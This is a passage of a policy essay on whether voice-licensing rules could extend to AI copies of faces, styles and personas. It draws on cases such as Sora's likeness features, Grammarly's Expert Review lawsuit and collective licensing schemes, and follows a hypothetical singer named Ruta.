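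The reply is weaker for anonymous accounts, which can reappear under new names, and it fails for private uses. If a scammer calls Ruta's mother and asks for money in Ruta's voice, he hasn't made a replica available to the public, so the NO FAKES Act wouldn't apply. He has committed fraud, but the police would have to find him. A consent check could prevent the call, but only if the cloning tool he used had one.

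## Which rules could carry over to faces, styles and personas

A scammer can imitate Ruta's face as well as her voice in a video call to her mother, or copy the way she writes in a text message. Companies have licensed synthetic voices for two decades, so lawmakers might look to those licences for rules on copying faces and writing styles.

### The argument from voices

The case for doing so has four premises:

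1. There is an identifiable person to ask. The company that builds a voicebank knows who sang for it.
2. There is a separate asset to license. A company can sell a voicebank without selling the singer's albums or her time.
3. The seller can enforce its terms, because buyers accept a contract before they get the product.
4. Many users prefer a lawful option if it is good and affordable.

If all this is true, a company can pay the person, sell an official copy and act against buyers who misuse it. The law is then needed only against strangers who copy her without a licence.

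Even voices don't fit the argument perfectly, because zero-shot cloning works without a voicebank and nobody has shown that cheap official voices reduce cloning. Faces, styles and personas should therefore be judged by whether they fit the argument worse than voices do.

### Faces

A copied face is usually easier to identify than a copied voice. But a photograph may show several people, most of whom have never licensed anything. A face is also harder to turn into a separate product. A film studio may pay for a detailed scan, but somebody who wants a ten-second video needs only a picture, and most people have already put pictures of themselves online.

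According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users of its video app, Sora, could record their own face and voice as a "character" and decide who else could put it in videos. They could revoke access at any time, see every video that included them, even other people's drafts, and set preferences for the character, such as always wearing a fedora. According to the law-review article *Forgiveness Before Permission*, the boxer and influencer Jake Paul called himself the first celebrity to use the feature, and OpenAI's Sam Altman announced plans to make money from these likenesses.

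This gave users more control than most voicebank singers have, but it worked less well for people who had not signed up. During the invitation-only launch, Sora produced videos with the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent, and he alerted SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several agents' organisations issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The opt-in rule, which had been OpenAI's policy from the start, was sound, but the software didn't enforce it. The parties did not say how many such videos users had made.

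Dead people can't opt in. OpenAI initially let Sora users depict historical figures, and paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his daughter Bernice complained, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*.

By March 2026 OpenAI had also weakened the rule for living people. Users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone pictured had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and watermarked them when users shared them. But it relied on the user's word that the others had consented, and it did not promise the people pictured that they could see the videos.

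OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the closing date for the developer version, according to its notice *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower business focus. The app was also losing popularity, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. None of these explanations concerns consent, so the closure is poor evidence that opt-in likenesses can't work.

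Sora may return in another form. In October, 杨 (2026) reported in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* that OpenAI was negotiating to hand it to a start-up that makes tools for professional filmmakers, though they had not agreed on terms. A filmmaking tool would fit the union's rules better than the app did, because film studios already sign contracts with performers.

YouTube looks for copies after people have published them. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with them. A creator submits an identity document and a short video of her face, and software then searches uploads for matches. She can ask YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube decides whether it breaks the privacy rules, considering factors such as whether it is a parody. At launch the tool searched for faces but not voices. Its main limit is that it can't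 detect whether the person agreed to the video, and YouTube warned creators that it might also show them genuine clips of themselves.

### Styles

Of the three, styles are the worst fit for consent and licensing rules. A publisher that wants a watercolour of a fox could ask any of hundreds of painters, and none of them can give consent for the others. One painter could still sell a model trained on her own fox paintings, and some publishers might pay for the convenience. But her contract would bind only her customers, and anyone else could still imitate her style for free.

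Music services have tried licensing, mostly for voices and recordings. In 2023 the singer Grimes invited anyone to release songs in an AI copy of her voice in return for half the royalties. Later that year YouTube tested Dream Track, which let a small group of American creators make songs of up to 30 seconds in the voices of nine consenting artists, including Charlie Puth and Sia. YouTube later turned Dream Track into a generator of instrumental music, so the test provides little evidence about lasting demand for licensed voices.

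Larger deals came out of lawsuits. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio's competitor Suno a month later. The companies planned licensed services for 2026 and said artists could choose whether to take part. Warner said this choice would cover artists' names, likenesses and voices. The announcements did not include the rates artists would earn.

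Deals like these could pay Ruta for training on her albums, but they don't make her style something a user has to license.

### Chatbots and Grammarly's experts

A chatbot can use someone's persona without using their voice or face. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly introduced Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. The journalist Julia Angwin alleges in her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), that the feature showed users the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside suggestions such as "Sharpen the opening". It did the same with hundreds of other people, including Stephen King, without asking them. Angwin learned about it from another journalist's article on 9 March 2026 and sued two days later.

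Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, withdrew the tool, which had also imitated dead academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. Superhuman's chief executive promised to redesign the feature and give experts more control, according to Claim Depot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent*. No ruling in the case is known, so Angwin's account remains an allegation.

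Grammarly had defended the feature by saying the experts' published works are publicly available, according to thehuman2ai's *Grammarly faces class action over AI expert review feature* (2026). That might matter in a copyright dispute, but Angwin is suing over the use of her name, under the publicity laws of New York and California. The NO FAKES Act would not have helped her, because Grammarly copied no voices or faces.

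The suit also shows that one person's claim may be worth little. California's statute provides at least $750 for each person whose name a company misuses. For 500 people, that minimum totals $375,000, far below the $5 million that Angwin's lawyers say is at stake, so most of the money would have to come from the company's profits or other losses. Angwin wants to sue on behalf of the group partly because individual claims might not cover the cost of a lawyer.

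An author could license an official version of an editing tool that uses their name, and improve it with unpublished notes and corrections. But the company needs permission only for the name, and it can often do without it. Any competent editor might tell a writer to sharpen the opening. If Grammarly had given that advice without naming anyone, Angwin would have had no claim over her identity, and most users might not have missed her.

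People who aren't famous are in a different position. In 2024 Drew Crecente found that a user of the chatbot service Character.AI had made a bot with the name and photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who was murdered in 2006. The service removed it after he complained. Licensing would not have helped, because the family did not want a bot at any price.

### What each feature needs

Specific written consent requires a signer who has the authority to give it and can picture the use in advance. A studio can meet both conditions when it scans an actor. One person's signature isn't enough for a group photograph of five people. An illustrator can consent to training on her own drawings, but not on behalf of everyone who works in her style. A chatbot's answers are as hard to predict as the songs people make with a voicebank, though its licence could still list permitted subjects and forbid medical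 advice.

Standing public terms, such as those for Hatsune Miku, suit uses that are frequent and fairly harmless. They must also rest on a legal right, or strangers can ignore them. Grimes could offer her voice on such terms because she had some claim to it. Terms for her style would have been little more than a request. Sora's settings let people give a similar permission for their faces, but a stranger can do more damage with a face than with a drawing of Miku. Open terms are riskier still for a chatbot that imitates a person, since users can make it express opinions the person never held.

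A separate licence can cover the uses of a character that don't involve a real person. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters, but the agreement excluded actors' faces and voices. OpenAI later ended that partnership, 杨 reports. Separating the character from the actor works well for Mickey Mouse but badly for a live-action role that audiences know by the actor's face, and it is irrelevant to a journalist who has never played a character.

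Minimum pay depends on workers who can organise and employers who will bargain with them. Film actors have both, but illustrators mostly work for themselves, and American competition law can treat freelancers who agree on prices as a cartel. The writers in Grammarly's tool had no common employer either, and Grammarly had not hired any of them. A collecting society, which licenses many people's works together and shares the fees, could do part of a union's job. The Swedish songwriters' society STIM introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025. In the United States, SAG-AFTRA has an agreement with Ethovox, a company owned by voice actors that is building a general voice model from licensed recordings. Such schemes can pay people even when nobody could recognise them in the output.

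A time limit works if somebody can switch the copy off. OpenAI could do this with Sora because the faces stayed on its servers, but nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded. A limit is especially useful for a persona, because people change their minds and a chatbot trained on old articles may repeat views its subject has abandoned. It has an odd effect for a style, because a publisher whose contract has expired might have to stop using a painter's style while competitors that never paid her could carry on.

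Duties on tool makers work only if their software can recognise what it must block. To block every private person's face, a company would need a reference picture of everyone, which would create another privacy problem. Names are easier to filter, but a user can describe Angwin's career without naming her. In *OpenAI closing its one-stop AI slop shop Sora is a cautionary tale*, the deepfake researcher Barrington proposes that Congress clarify that Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability for harm their own products create. That would give companies a reason to improve their filters, but it wouldn't make styles easier to recognise.

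| Feature | Faces | Styles | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific written consent | Works for performers; difficult for group photographs | Works for training on an artist's work, but not for the style | Possible if the licence lists subjects and limits |
| Standing public terms | Possible for mild uses on one service | Strangers can ignore them | Risky, because users can invent opinions |
| Separate licences for person and character | Works for animation; difficult for live-action roles | Irrelevant, since a style is neither | Helps only if the person also plays an invented figure |
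| Collective minimum pay | Works for actors | Collecting societies could pay for training | Rarely possible without a common employer |
| Time limits | Work on a company's own servers | Bind only those who signed | Work well, because a company can remove a name |
| Duties on tool makers | Possible, but need reference pictures | Can block names but not descriptions | Can block names but not descriptions |

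### Objections to licensing

Most people have no union and nothing that a company wants to buy. SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 people, roughly one in 2,100 Americans. A defender of licensing can reply that a person can have a right even if no one wants to buy a license. The NO FAKES Act would protect everyone and entitle an unknown person to the same minimum damages as a star. The law-firm blog Byte Back points out that employees and students could use it.

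That reply supports a general right to refuse, which is only one part of the voice model. The rest, including royalties, character terms and union scale, does not help a teacher whose pupils put his face in a humiliating video.

Another objection is to opt-out systems, which allow copying until somebody complains. When Sora launched, users made videos of well-known cartoon characters, and the studios objected. SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said rights holders couldn't feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). Within days of the launch, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to move from opt-out to opt-in (Michigan Public, 2025).

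A central register could reduce the work of opting out, and so could automatic detection. Suppose 50 services each have an opt-out form that takes 20 minutes. Ruta would spend almost 17 hours on them and would have to fill in another whenever a new service appeared. With a central register she would fill in only one, but people who had never heard of the register would be unprotected. An opt-in register would avoid this problem, because companies would check it for people who had agreed and leave everyone else alone.

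The objection that licensing makes copying normal is harder to answer. Sam Gregory, who runs the human-rights group WITNESS, said that in six months Sora had "normalized a world" in which people are unsure what they are seeing, and that the consequences would outlast the app (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). Licensed copies could add to this uncertainty. If celebrities regularly endorse products through replicas, viewers can no longer treat an advertisement's artificial look as a sign that the endorsement may be fake.

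One reply is that unlicensed copies were spreading anyway, and that banning licensed ones would mainly hurt people who want to use their own replicas, such as singers who have lost their voices. That is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that licensing is harmless. Clear labels would help somewhat if viewers notice them and users can't easily crop them out.

### Rules that don't depend on a market

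Data-protection law is based on a person's control over information about her, regardless of what that information is worth. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis to use a photograph or recording of an identifiable living person. She can ask the company to delete the data, and a regulator can act even if she doesn't sue. These rules suit the teacher better than a licence does, and they can apply during training, before anyone has published a copy.

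The GDPR can be hard to enforce against companies outside the EU. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from pictures on the internet. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. The law exempts purely personal activities and doesn't protect the dead. It also wouldn't give an artist control over her style, because a way of painting that many people share is not information about her.

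Dignity-based rules depend instead on whether a copy harms the person. The Japanese Justice Ministry's panel thought that even an AI video posted out of curiosity could violate an actor's personal rights, because people have an interest in keeping their likeness out of other people's control and in not being shown doing things they never did.

This flexibility means an app's developer can't easily predict how a court will rule. A Japanese court weighs the person's position and the purpose and manner of the use, then decides whether the harm exceeds what people must tolerate. A narrower rule is clearer but leaves gaps. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it applies only to visual depictions, so a cloned voice reading an obscene text would fall outside it.

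Neither approach pays performers who lose work to replicas. Both could protect people who don't want to be copied, while licences and union agreements govern those who want to sell the right to copy them.

### Ruta on the ferry

Suppose a ferry company wants an AI guide on its screens that looks, sounds and behaves like Ruta. She signs a three-year licence for her face and voice, limited to sightseeing and the weather, and the company keeps the model on its own servers. This is close to a good voice contract, most of whose terms carry over easily. The guide doesn't include the character Pim, so the company needs nothing from Pim's owner.

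The photograph the company uses to build Ruta's face also shows Otto, her accordionist. If the software puts Otto on the screens too, her signature doesn't cover him. He has no fans and no union, and the company would never have paid for his face, but he may still want it removed. In Europe he could rely on data-protection law, while a licensing system would offer him only a payment he hadn't asked for.

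If Ruta refuses, and the company invents a guide with a different face and voice but her raincoat, greeting and whisper, she is in much the same position as she was with the umbrella company's robot. Her best hope is a persona claim in California.

If the company replaces the guide with a text chatbot called "Ask Ruta", her name gives her a claim much like Angwin's. If it renames the bot "Ask a Sailor", that claim probably disappears, even if the bot still jokes about the weather exactly as she does. In Europe, she might still object if the company had trained it on her interviews. The company could avoid that objection by hiring a comedy writer to imitate her jokes instead.
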